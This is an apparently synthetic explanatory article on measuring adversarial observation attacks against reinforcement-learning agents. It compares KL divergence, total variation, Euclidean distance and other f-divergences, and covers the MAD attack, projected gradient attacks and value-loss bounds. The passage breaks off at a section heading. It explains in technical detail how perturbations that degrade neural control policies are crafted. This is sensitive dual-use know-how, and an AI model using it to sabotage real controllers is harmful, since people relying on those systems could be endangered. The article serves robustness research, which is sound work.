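# KL divergence as a measure of adversarial attack strength in reinforcement learning, compared with Euclidean distance, other f-divergences and minimum reward

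## Attacks on what an agent observes, and three ways to measure their strength

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which an agent, usually a neural network, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The agent depends on its observations, such as sensor readings or the pixels of a game screen. An observation attack slightly alters those inputs while the agent is running, so that the agent picks worse actions. Researchers need a measure of attack strength to compare attacks or to claim that a defence works. They use at least three: how much the input changed, how much the agent's action probabilities changed, and how much reward the agent lost. They most often measure the change in action probabilities with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory that compares two probability distributions.

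### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a simulated two-legged robot has to walk forward. Its *state* is everything about its situation that affects what happens next: joint angles, joint speeds and torso tilt. Its *action* at each time step is the set of torques it applies to its joints. The simulator then returns a new state and a number, the *reward*, which rises with forward speed. The agent's *policy*, written π(a|s), assigns a probability to each action given an observation. In a video game, the policy spreads probability over a handful of joystick moves. The robot's torques vary continuously, so its policy is usually a bell curve centred on a preferred torque for each joint.

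The agent aims for a large total reward over time. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts: a reward k steps ahead has γᵏ times the weight of a reward now. The *value* V(s) is the discounted total that the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. If the robot is tipping forward, planting the front foot has a high action value and folding the front knee has a low one, because a fall ends the walk. The two quantities fit together simply:

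V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a)

Many training methods also fit a second network, the *critic*, which estimates V or Q.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, put observation attacks into mathematical form. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities with which one state follows another. To this they added an adversary ν, a function that takes the true state s and returns a false one, ν(s). A time step then runs as follows:

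1. The environment is in state s.
2. The adversary shows the agent ν(s), which must lie in a set B(s) of permitted observations.
3. The agent draws its action from π(·|ν(s)).
4. The environment moves on from s, not from ν(s), and pays the reward that belongs to s.

A false sensor reading affects a robot's physical state only through the controller's response to it. Suppose the tilt sensor reports a backward lean of two degrees when the torso is upright. The robot corrects for a lean that isn't there, and this correction changes its next true state. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the perturbation likewise enters the controller's input, while the physical state evolves under its own dynamics. Other work on robustness lets the adversary change the physics itself, such as the robot's mass or the friction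 of the floor, which is a different problem. Ordinary sensor noise is also a different problem, because it follows fixed probabilities, whereas an adversary deliberately picks the worst reading.

For a fixed policy, the strongest adversary is the one that makes the agent's value as low as possible in every state. Zhang and colleagues showed that the value under this adversary, Ṽ, satisfies a recursive equation:

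Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Q̃(s, a)

Here Q̃ is the action value when the attack continues in later steps. The false observation ŝ appears only inside the policy, and the true state s determines each action's value. Zhang and colleagues proved that repeatedly applying the equation converges to the right answer, so the worst possible loss of reward is well-defined. It is hard to compute, though, because the equation covers every state and a walking robot has a continuum of them.

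In an ordinary decision process, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any randomised one. A defender under attack has no such guarantee, and there may be no single policy that is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues built a three-state example in which the policy that is optimal without an attack gets no reward once the adversary swaps the observations, while a policy that acts at random still gets some.

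In practice B(s) is nearly always a ball around the true observation, containing every ŝ with ‖ŝ − s‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the *perturbation budget*. The norm is usually ℓ∞, which measures the largest change to any single coordinate, so each sensor reading or pixel may change by at most ε.

### Input change, action shift and reward loss

The norm of the input change is the easiest measure to compute. It requires no knowledge of the agent, and it often corresponds to something physical, such as a sensor's tolerance or the point at which a human would notice altered pixels. However, its units vary between papers, so the same value of ε may not represent the same size of change. Zhang and colleagues apply ε to normalised robot states, while *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* applies it to raw sensor coordinates, which makes its budgets specific to each environment.

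The norm also predicts damage poorly. In the 2020 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, an undefended agent on Walker2d, a standard simulated walker, earned an average reward of about 4,620 per episode. Random noise within a budget of 0.05 reduced the average to 4,480, while an attack with the same budget that used a learned estimate of action value reduced it to 914.

*Action shift* is the difference between the policy's output on the true observation, π(·|s), and its output on the false one, π(·|ŝ). An attacker who can read the policy's probabilities can compute it at every time step without knowing anything about the task. *Reward loss* is usually the attacker's goal. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, defines the attacker's objective as minimizing long-term cumulative reward. One can estimate the loss for a single step using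 Q, or measure it over a whole episode by running the attack and adding up the agent's rewards.

An attack that shifts the agent's actions more does not necessarily reduce its reward more. If the robot has two equally good ways of taking a step, an attack can move nearly all the probability from one to the other without reducing the reward. But when the robot is close to falling, even a modest shift can make it fall and end the walk.

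Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) explain in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* that minimising total reward by gradient methods requires a reward function and a model of the environment that the attacker knows and can differentiate. They had both for a swinging pendulum, so they could optimise the attack directly, over four windows of 50 time steps each. Where part of the system is unknown or not differentiable, attackers commonly solve the simpler problem of finding the permitted perturbation that changes the policy's output most at each step, regardless of the effect on the final reward. These attackers use action shift as a stand-in for reward loss. The main alternative is a trained adversary, which learns by reinforcement learning to minimise the agent's reward.

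### Distances between action distributions

Let P be the distribution over actions given the true observation, and Q̂ the distribution given the false one. The KL divergence from P to Q̂ is

KL(P ‖ Q̂) = Σₐ P(a) log [ P(a) / Q̂(a) ]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It has no upper limit, and is infinite if Q̂ gives zero probability to an action that has positive probability under P. It is also asymmetric. Below, *forward KL* means KL(P ‖ Q̂), from clean to perturbed, and *reverse KL* means KL(Q̂ ‖ P).

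KL belongs to a family of measures built from probability ratios, the *f-divergences*:

D_f(P ‖ Q̂) = Σₐ Q̂(a) f( P(a) / Q̂(a) )

where f is any convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives forward KL, and f(t) = −log t gives reverse KL. Choosing f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives the *total variation distance*:

TV(P, Q̂) = ½ Σₐ |P(a) − Q̂(a)|

This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, and it is at most 1. For continuous actions, the sums become integrals.

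The *Euclidean distance* is not an f-divergence. Between two vectors x and y it is

‖x − y‖₂ = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² )

Some papers apply it to observations, where it serves as a perturbation budget. Others apply it to the actions themselves or to vectors of action probabilities.

Suppose a simplified robot chooses among three torques with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an attack changes these to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Forward KL is then about 0.085 and reverse KL about 0.092 (with natural logarithms), total variation is 0.2, and the Euclidean distance between the probability vectors is about 0.245.

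### KL as the objective, the norm as the budget

These quantities play different roles in an attack. In the usual arrangement, which Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) set out in their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, the attacker solves

maximise D( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) ) over ŝ, subject to ‖ŝ − s‖ ≤ ε

With forward KL as D, this is the maximal action difference (MAD) attack of Zhang and colleagues. The survey also describes the reverse problem, in which the attacker looks for the smallest input change that pushes the divergence past a chosen threshold. In both versions, the attacker wants a small norm and a large divergence.

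Researchers seldom use KL as the budget, or cap on what the attacker may do, because a budget is meant to describe a limit on the attacker's access or visibility, such as a sensor tolerance. The KL shift describes the victim's response, which the attacker wants to be large. Trust region policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, does use KL as a limit, to control how far the policy moves in one training update.

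Attackers usually solve the maximisation by *projected gradient ascent*, often called projected gradient descent (PGD) in the literature. The attacker computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the observation, which is the direction in which a small change raises the objective fastest, and moves the observation a short way along it. If the result falls outside the permitted ball, the attacker moves it back to the nearest point inside. For an ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping each coordinate to within ε of its true value. According to Schott and colleagues, the attack typically takes tens to hundreds of passes through the network for each observation.

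The KL divergence is zero at the true observation, which is its minimum, so the gradient there is also zero and an attack that starts from that point never moves. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding random noise to the gradient steps. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a slightly noisy copy of the observation and then takes 50 or 100 steps. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the basic method, running MAD by projected gradient ascent inside a norm ball, and notes that the attack does not account for reward or safety cost.

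### From image classifiers to game-playing agents

The technique came from image classification, where researchers had found that tiny changes to the pixels could make a network mislabel a picture. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied it to agents playing four Atari games. They used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step and, in its ℓ∞ version, moves every pixel by exactly ε in whichever direction raises a loss. Their loss was the cross-entropy between the policy's output and a distribution that puts all its weight on the policy's most probable action, a*. This equals −log π(a*|ŝ), which is also the forward KL when that distribution replaces the clean policy. The 2017 loss is therefore similar to the later KL objective, but it uses only the top action from the clean policy. Unlike the gradient of full KL, its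 gradient does not generally vanish at the true observation unless the policy already puts all its probability on a*, so one step is enough to do harm.

In many cases a budget of 0.001, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, cut the agent's score by half or more. Storing the frame as an ordinary 8-bit image would erase a change that small. Huang and colleagues also tried a budget on the sum of all pixel changes (the ℓ1 norm), which lets the attacker concentrate the whole change on a few pixels. This lowered scores the most. In one Pong frame, the best such perturbation added a fake ball below the real one. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), an independent study submitted to the same workshop, also found that very small perturbations fooled such agents. Three years later, Zhang and colleagues lowered an undefended Pong agent's score from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum,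 using ten gradient steps per frame and a budget of 1/255.

Recent papers sometimes report all three kinds of strength together. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, an agent that acts using a learned internal model of its environment, while it controlled a simulated walker from camera images. Every attack had the same ℓ∞ budget of 24/255. The table gives four of the six attacks they compared. UAP-RL adds one fixed pattern to every frame, PA-AD is a trained adversary, and CIVA, their own method, is guided by the agent's critic. Structural similarity measures how alike the clean and altered images are, and equals 1 when they are identical.

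| Attack | Structural similarity | KL shift in actions | Episode reward | Reward drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | – | 952 | – |
| MAD | 0.748 | 0.753 | 935 | 1.8% |
| UAP-RL | 0.656 | 1.000 | 731 | 23.3% |
| PA-AD | 0.35 | 1.35 | 787 | 17.4% |
| CIVA | 0.710 | 1.130 | 704 | 26.1% |

All six attacks had the same budget, but they altered the images by very different amounts. PA-AD changed the action probabilities the most but ranked only fourth in reward loss, so Wang and colleagues conclude that KL alone is insufficient. On Pong, however, CIVA and MAD ranked first and second in both KL and reward loss.

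These are averages over five episodes per attack, so small gaps mean little. MAD is designed to maximise KL, yet it produced the lowest KL of the six attacks on the walker. PA-AD reached 1.35 under the same budget, so MAD's optimiser probably stopped well short of the largest available shift, although each attack also leads the robot through different states. MAD's 1.8% reward drop is therefore weak evidence about the effect of truly maximising KL. Variants of CIVA that differ in one component give a better comparison. When Wang and colleagues replaced the critic's gradient with that of the agent's one-step reward predictor, the attack still shifted the actions by a KL of 1.054 but reduced the walker's reward by only 4.8%. When they kept the critic and removed the smoothing of the perturbation over time, KL was lower, at 0.798, but the reward dropped by 26.8%.

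## Why a small divergence limits the loss of reward

The main theoretical argument for measuring attacks by KL comes from a theorem in the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues. According to this theorem, if no permitted false observation can change the agent's action probabilities much, then no adversary can reduce the agent's value much. The MAD attack is based on the same theorem but relies on its converse, which the proof doesn't support.

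### The theorem and its proof

Let V(s) be the agent's value without an attack and Ṽ(s) its value under the strongest adversary. Theorem 5 of the paper states that, for every state s,

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α · max TV( π(·|s′), π(·|ŝ) )

α = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1−γ)² ] max|R|

The maximum on the right is over all states s′ and all permitted false observations ŝ in B(s′), and max|R| is the largest absolute reward in a single step. α depends on the task and not on the policy, so the policy affects the bound only through its most sensitive state, even if the agent rarely visits that state.

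The three-state example from the previous section shows both extremes. The random policy has a total variation of 0 everywhere, and its value is 50 with or without the adversary. The policy that is optimal without an attack has a total variation of 1, and its value falls from 100 to 0.

The proof first treats the adversary as part of the agent's policy. The strongest adversary always shows the same false observation ν(s) in a given state s, so the attacked agent behaves exactly like an unattacked agent with a different policy, π′(a|s) = π(a|ν(s)). The rest of the proof bounds how much the values of two policies can differ in the same environment if their action probabilities are close in every state.

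That problem also comes up in training, where each update replaces a policy with a slightly different one. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) bounds how much one update can change the policy's value, in order to keep a simulated robot within safety limits while it learns. The bound has two terms. The first measures the reward gained or lost when the new policy chooses the actions in the states that the old policy visits. The second accounts for the different states that the new actions lead to, and contains the factor 2γ/(1−γ)², which becomes very large as γ approaches 1.

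Zhang and colleagues then bound both terms for the worst case. No reward is larger in magnitude than max|R|, and the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities add up to twice the total variation. The first term is therefore at most 2 max|R| times the total variation, and the second is at most 2γ/(1−γ)² max|R| times the total variation. Adding the two coefficients gives α.

In this derivation, Zhang and colleagues mistakenly leave out the division by 1−γ in Achiam and colleagues' first term. Restoring it gives α = 2 max|R|/(1−γ)². For γ = 0.99 and rewards of size at most 1, this raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000, so the conclusions below hardly change.

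### From total variation to KL

Total variation is hard to compute for most distributions over continuous actions, since it requires an integral of |π(a|s) − π(a|ŝ)| over the whole action space. Zhang and colleagues get round this with Pinsker's inequality, which holds for any two distributions:

TV(P, Q̂) ≤ √( ½ KL(P ‖ Q̂) )

Substituting this into the theorem gives a bound in terms of KL:

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α √( ½ max KL( π(·|s′) ‖ π(·|ŝ) ) )

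Pinsker's limit is sometimes close to the true total variation. For the robot whose torque probabilities went from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the forward KL of 0.085 gives a limit of 0.206, and the true figure is 0.2. But once KL passes 2, the limit is above 1, which is no use because total variation can never exceed 1.

The inequality also has no general converse, so a large KL doesn't guarantee a large total variation, let alone a large loss of reward. Suppose the clean policy gives an action a probability of 0.001 and the attack reduces this to zero. Forward KL is then infinite, but total variation may be as low as 0.001.

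Total variation is symmetric, so Pinsker's inequality also holds for reverse KL. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this to swap the direction of KL in a guarantee about training updates. That guarantee goes back to *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which used the weaker inequality TV² ≤ KL. The theorem therefore gives an attacker no reason to prefer forward KL to reverse KL.

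KL is preferable to total variation mostly for practical reasons. When the policy is Gaussian (a bell curve over torques), KL has an exact formula in the means and spreads. If the spread is fixed, the formula reduces to half the square of a rescaled Euclidean distance between the means. The formula is smooth, so an attacker can follow its gradient back through the network to the observation. Total variation contains absolute values, which have kinks wherever the two probabilities are equal, and at the clean observation they are all equal. It also levels off near 1, so its gradient becomes small once the two distributions barely overlap.

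When two deterministic policies choose different actions, their total variation is 1 and their KL divergence is infinite, so neither measure distinguishes a tiny error in torque from a complete reversal. Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the action, which makes the divergence grow with the distance between the two torques. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) argues more generally that total variation is less informative than the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far probability has to move. The paper proves a Wasserstein version of its bound, but that version uses the distance between distributions over next states rather than actions.

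### Deriving the maximal action difference attack

By the theorem, an attacker can reduce the value by ℓ only if at least one false observation shifts the action probabilities by a total variation of ℓ/α or more. An attacker that knows nothing about the reward can reasonably look for the largest shift available. The MAD attack does this at every time step, measuring the shift with forward KL. This is a heuristic, because a larger KL raises the upper bound on the loss of value, but the actual loss may be well below that bound.

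Zhang and colleagues had three reasons for wanting an attack that doesn't use the agent's critic. First, a poorly trained critic misdirects the attack. Second, the agent doesn't use the critic after training. Third, some popular training methods, including proximal policy optimization (PPO), learn only the state value V, not the action value Q. An attacker can still search for the observation ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ), but V(ŝ) is the value of actually being in ŝ. A sensor reading that shows a robot falling has a low value, but the robot's reaction to it might do no harm if the robot is upright.

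MAD searches by projected gradient ascent, starting from the true observation and adding Gaussian noise to the gradient at each step. With an ℓ∞ budget, it then keeps only the sign of each coordinate of the noisy gradient, so every coordinate of ŝ moves the same distance before clipping.

The formula for the gradient shows why the attack can't start without the noise. For a finite set of actions,

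∇ KL( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ) ) = − Σₐ [ π(a|s) / π(a|ŝ) ] ∇π(a|ŝ)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to ŝ. At ŝ = s every ratio is 1, which leaves minus the gradient of Σₐ π(a|ŝ). That sum is 1 for every observation, so its gradient is zero. On the first pass the attack therefore has nothing but noise to follow, and each coordinate moves up or down at random. From the second pass onwards, the policy's own gradient also has an effect.

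The same zero gradient arises in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), a method for training classifiers whose predictions stay stable under small input changes. Close to the clean input, KL is approximately ½ rᵀHr, where r is the perturbation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The most damaging direction for a given Euclidean length is the one in which KL curves upward most steeply. The method finds it by *power iteration*, which starts with a random direction and repeatedly multiplies it by H and rescales the result. It doesn't need to compute H itself, because the gradient after a small displacement from the clean input is approximately H times that displacement. One iteration therefore requires only a small random displacement and one gradient computation, and it was enough for high performance on various benchmark datasets. This helps to explain why starting from a slightly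 noisy copy of the observation, as Duan and colleagues do, also avoids the zero gradient.

Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, so the KL that MAD finds may be smaller than the largest KL possible within the budget. The theorem requires the true maximum over every state and every permitted observation, or an upper bound on it. A low KL under MAD therefore does not prove that the agent is safe, because the search may have missed a larger value.

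### How small the divergence has to be

Suppose every reward lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, as it was for Zhang and colleagues' PPO agents. Every value then lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200. With α = 19,802, the theorem guarantees a loss below 200 only if total variation is below 200/19,802, or about 0.0101. Pinsker's inequality guarantees this only when KL is below 2 × 0.0101², or about 0.0002. At any larger KL, the KL bound exceeds the largest possible loss.

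For a Gaussian policy over one torque, a KL divergence of 0.0002 corresponds to moving the mean torque by about 2% of the policy's standard deviation. Wang and colleagues' attacks on their simulated walker produced KL divergences between 0.75 and 1.35, thousands of times larger.

The threshold doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, because α and the largest possible loss grow in proportion. But it depends heavily on the discount factor, as the following calculation shows for rewards of size at most 1.

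| Discount factor γ | α | Largest possible loss | Total variation must be below | KL must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 182 | 20 | 0.110 | 0.024 |
| 0.99 | 19,802 | 200 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| 0.999 | 1,998,002 | 2,000 | 0.0010 | 0.000002 |

Achiam and colleagues had the same difficulty in training. For discount factors near 1, their bound leads to penalties so large that the agent might learn only in very small steps. They set a fixed limit on the average KL divergence per update instead.

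The theorem is partly too pessimistic, but some tasks are this fragile. For example, an agent on a ledge earns 1 per step for standing still. If it steps off, it gets −1 for that step and every later one. Without an attack it never steps off, and its value is 100. If an attack raises the probability of stepping off from 0 to 0.01 at every step, which is a total variation of 0.01 and a forward KL of about 0.01, the agent's value falls to about −0.5. This shift of one percentage point causes about half of the largest possible loss, and the theorem's limit of 198 is only about twice the actual loss.

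An idea from the proof in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* explains the threshold. If two distributions have a total variation of 0.01, it is possible to draw one action from each so that the two agree 99% of the time. If a clean agent and an attacked agent run side by side with their random choices linked in this way, their histories are identical until the first disagreement, and the chance of 100 steps without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With γ = 0.99, most of an agent's value comes from roughly the next 100 steps, so a total variation of 0.01 is large enough to matter. In general, the threshold on total variation is close to 1−γ.

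In the ledge example, the loss approaches 20,000 times the total variation as the shift gets smaller. The corrected constant, which restores the missing division, is therefore the smallest one that works, and the published 19,802 is up to 1% too low.

In most tasks, mistakes do less harm than they do on a ledge, and for these tasks the theorem is more useful as a guide to design than as a guarantee. Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, extended the theorem to the size of the input change. They assume that the policy network is *Lipschitz*, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. A small input change then limits KL, which limits total variation, which limits the loss of value. Their defence therefore rounds each sensor reading to one of a few learned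 levels, which removes many perturbations before they reach the policy. On Walker2d, the rounding raised an agent's robustness score under MAD from 42 to 65. This score averages normalised reward over a range of attack budgets.

Luu and colleagues also found a high rank correlation between the input change left after rounding and the relative loss of reward. This supports the idea that shrinking a perturbation protects reward. But the correlation is little help in choosing between measures of action shift, because a perturbation that rounding removes before it reaches the policy has no effect on any of them.

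### Why the converse fails

By the theorem, a small divergence in every state implies a small loss of reward, but a large divergence does not imply a large loss. If the ledge were replaced with two buttons that both give a reward of 1 and leave the agent where it was, an attack that changed the button probabilities from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.01 and 0.99 would not reduce the agent's reward. The forward KL of this attack is about 4.5, some 450 times the KL on the ledge.

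Zhang and colleagues' bound ignores this difference because it replaces everything about the task with max|R|. Achiam and colleagues have a version of their bound that keeps the difference by using the *advantage* of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better that action is than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. Instead of the largest reward, this version contains the largest average advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's actions in any state. Both buttons have an advantage of zero, so it correctly gives a maximum loss of zero however far the probabilities move. But it requires the action values, which an attacker without a good critic doesn't have.

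MAD also ignores the advantage, so it can use its whole budget on changes that barely reduce the agent's reward. On Walker2d, Zhang and colleagues found that an undefended agent averaged a reward of 4,469 under MAD and 4,480 under random noise with the same budget, a gap far smaller than the variation between episodes.

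## How KL ranks attacks compared with Euclidean distance and other f-divergences

The MAD attack searches for the false observation that gives the largest forward KL. An attacker could instead maximise reverse KL, total variation or the Euclidean distance between torques, and might then choose a different observation. For the Gaussian policies common in robot control, maximising any f-divergence selects the same observation as KL if the width of the Gaussian is fixed, but maximising Euclidean distance may select a different one. For policies that choose among a few discrete actions, different f-divergences, even forward and reverse KL, can rank two attacks in opposite orders.

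### KL between two Gaussian policies

Suppose a robot draws its torques from a Gaussian distribution. A network computes the mean μ(s) from the observation s, while the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the torques scatter around the mean, is the same for every observation. Zhang and colleagues assume this form for their PPO agents, with a diagonal Σ, so each torque has its own standard deviation σᵢ. A false observation ŝ therefore changes only the mean, by δ = μ(ŝ) − μ(s).

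Write an action drawn from the clean policy as a = μ(s) + z, where z is the random part. The logarithm of the probability ratio is

log [ π(a|s) / π(a|ŝ) ] = ½ (z − δ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − δ) − ½ zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z = ½ δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ − zᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

Forward KL is the average of this quantity over the clean policy's actions. Since z averages to zero, the last term drops out:

KL( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ) ) = ½ δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ = ½ d²

Here d is the *Mahalanobis distance* between the two means. With a diagonal Σ, d² = Σᵢ (δᵢ/σᵢ)², so d measures each torque's shift in units of that torque's standard deviation. Swapping the two policies replaces δ with −δ, which leaves d² unchanged, so forward and reverse KL are equal for these policies.

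### Why every f-divergence gives the same ranking

Other f-divergences have different formulas, but for these policies they too depend only on d. Nielsen and Okamura (2022), in *On the f-divergences between densities of a multivariate location or scale family*, trace this result to a 1966 paper by Ali and Silvey. The argument relies on the fact that f-divergences use only the ratio of two probabilities, which stays the same under any invertible change in how one writes the actions:

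1. Rescale the torques so that Σ becomes the identity matrix. The two policies are now round bell curves of width 1, with centres a distance d apart.
2. Rotate the axes so that the whole shift lies along one of them. Along every other axis the two curves are identical, so those axes cancel out of the ratio.
3. What remains is a comparison of two one-dimensional bell curves of width 1, one centred at 0 and the other at d.

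The divergence never falls as d grows. Suppose we multiply a random draw from either curve by a number c between 0 and 1, then add independent Gaussian noise with variance 1 − c². This leaves the curve at 0 unchanged and moves the curve at d to cd. Processing two distributions in the same way can't increase any f-divergence between them (the data-processing inequality), so the divergence at cd is at most the divergence at d.

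Nielsen and Okamura prove the stronger result that the divergence strictly increases with d if f is twice differentiable with a positive second derivative. Total variation doesn't meet this condition, because its f has a kink, but its explicit formula also increases with d. The theorem also covers other bell-shaped densities, including the heavy-tailed Cauchy, if they depend only on the rescaled distance from the centre and fall as that distance grows. In the Cauchy case, KL is not half the squared Mahalanobis distance, but it still gives the same ranking.

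The table below uses four more measures. The *chi-squared divergence* is Σₐ (Q̂(a) − P(a))² / P(a). The *squared Hellinger distance* is 1 − Σₐ √(P(a) Q̂(a)), and the *Bhattacharyya distance* is −ln Σₐ √(P(a) Q̂(a)). The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* is the average of KL(P ‖ M) and KL(Q̂ ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q̂).

Suppose the robot's actions have standard deviations of 0.1 for the ankle torque and 1.0 for the hip torque. One attack moves the mean ankle torque by 0.2, or two standard deviations. Another moves the mean hip torque by 1, or one standard deviation. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

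| Measure | Formula | Ankle shift of 0.2 (d = 2) | Hip shift of 1 (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward or reverse KL | d²/2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Chi-squared | exp(d²) − 1 | 53.6 | 1.72 |
| Bhattacharyya | d²/8 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Squared Hellinger | 1 − exp(−d²/8) | 0.393 | 0.118 |
| Jensen-Shannon | no closed formula | 0.337 | 0.111 |
| Total variation | 2Φ(d/2) − 1 | 0.683 | 0.383 |
| Euclidean | ‖δ‖ | 0.2 | 1 |

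Nielsen and Okamura's own table has a different entry for chi-squared, 1 − exp(−d²/2). This must be a misprint, since their general formula for divergences of this type gives exp(d²) − 1. The Jensen-Shannon values come from a curve they fitted to simulations and are halved here to match the definition above.

Every measure except Euclidean distance ranks the ankle attack as stronger. An attacker who searches the same permitted observations with any of those measures will therefore find the same best observation, if the search succeeds.

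Duan and colleagues attack with the Bhattacharyya distance because, they argue, it is sensitive to subtle differences between policies. It equals −ln(1 − H²), where H² is the squared Hellinger distance, so the two always rank attacks the same way, although the Bhattacharyya distance is not itself an f-divergence. When the policy's covariance is fixed, the Bhattacharyya distance is also exactly a quarter of KL, so their gradients have the same sign in every coordinate. Duan and colleagues' algorithm uses only these signs, so apart from rounding errors it would take the same steps with either measure if it started from the same noisy copy of the observation. Any difference in reward between KL and the Bhattacharyya distance on such a policy must come from something else, such as different random starts or chance variation between episodes.

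The agreement holds for a single observation but not for averages over an episode. Suppose one attack shifts the policy by d = 1 at every step, and another shifts it by d = 3 at one step in five and leaves it unchanged at the rest. Average KL is 0.5 for the first attack and 0.9 for the second, but average total variation is 0.383 for the first and 0.173 for the second, which reverses the ranking. KL grows with the square of the distance, so a few large shifts can dominate its average. Episode-level figures, such as the KL shifts that Wang and colleagues report for their attacks, therefore depend on the choice of divergence even when the best perturbation at each step does not.

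### Euclidean and Wasserstein distance

The Euclidean distance between the means ignores Σ, so the hip attack is five times as strong as the ankle attack by that measure, whereas the ankle attack is four times as strong as the hip attack by KL. The *2-Wasserstein distance* is the square root of the average squared distance that probability moves when one distribution is turned into the other by the plan that minimizes that average. If two Gaussians have the same covariance, this plan shifts all the probability by δ, so the 2-Wasserstein distance is ‖δ‖ and gives the same ranking as Euclidean distance.

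The standard deviations limit how much the two rankings can differ. If σ_min is the smallest and σ_max the largest, then

‖δ‖² / (2σ_max²) ≤ KL ≤ ‖δ‖² / (2σ_min²)

For the robot above, KL is between 0.5 and 50 times the squared length of the shift, and the hip and ankle attacks reach the two limits. Luu and colleagues use the upper limit to prove that a small input change leads to a small loss of value. The two limits are equal only when the spread is the same in every direction, which is also the only case where KL and Euclidean distance always rank attacks the same way.

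The objective of Zhang and colleagues' MAD attack therefore depends on the agent. On PPO agents, the attack weights each torque using the learned Σ. Agents trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) output a single torque vector with no spread, so Zhang and colleagues set Σ to the identity matrix, and the attack maximises the Euclidean distance between the clean and perturbed torques.

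Neither weighting is clearly right. Euclidean distance depends on the units. If an engineer recorded the ankle torque in units a tenth as large, the ankle shift would become 2 and outrank the hip shift of 1, while KL wouldn't change. But KL's scale comes from the agent's exploration noise during training. A small σ may mean that the task requires precision at that joint, so that a small shift there matters a lot, but training may also have reduced the noise for some other reason. And if the robot's operators switch off the noise after training and apply the mean torque directly, Σ has no effect on the robot's motion, although it still determines which perturbation MAD selects.

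Some agents keep each torque within the motor's limits by passing it through a smooth, invertible function, such as a hyperbolic tangent, which leaves every f-divergence unchanged. Others clip the torque at the limit, so many different requested torques become the same applied torque. An attack that pushes the requested torque further past the limit can then have a large KL but barely affect the robot.

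### When the spread depends on the observation

Some policies also compute their standard deviation from the observation, so an attack can change the width of the bell curve as well as its centre. For a single torque, with clean standard deviation σ and perturbed standard deviation σ̂, the general formula that Zhang and colleagues give becomes

KL = ln(σ̂/σ) + (σ² + δ²) / (2σ̂²) − ½

Forward and reverse KL differ when an attack changes the standard deviation. Suppose the clean standard deviation is 1 and the mean stays fixed. Forward KL is 0.807 for an attack that halves the standard deviation and 0.318 for one that doubles it, and the values swap for reverse KL. Total variation, squared Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon each have the same value for both attacks, because they are symmetric and depend only on the ratio of the two standard deviations. The 2-Wasserstein distance is 0.5 for halving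 and 1 for doubling, so it ranks doubling as stronger.

An attacker who maximises forward KL therefore has a reason to make the policy's torques less random. Because δ² is divided by the perturbed variance, narrowing the distribution also increases the KL that any shift in the mean produces. A shift of 1 gives a forward KL of 0.5 at the original width, but 2.81 if the attack also halves the standard deviation. Some of this increase may have little to do with harm, since halving the standard deviation alone does not change the robot's average torque.

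Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for continuous control, normally learns a policy of this kind. Luu and colleagues attacked SAC agents by maximising forward KL, although the derivation behind their defence assumes a constant variance. The equivalence between f-divergences may therefore not hold in their experiments.

### Forward and reverse KL for discrete actions

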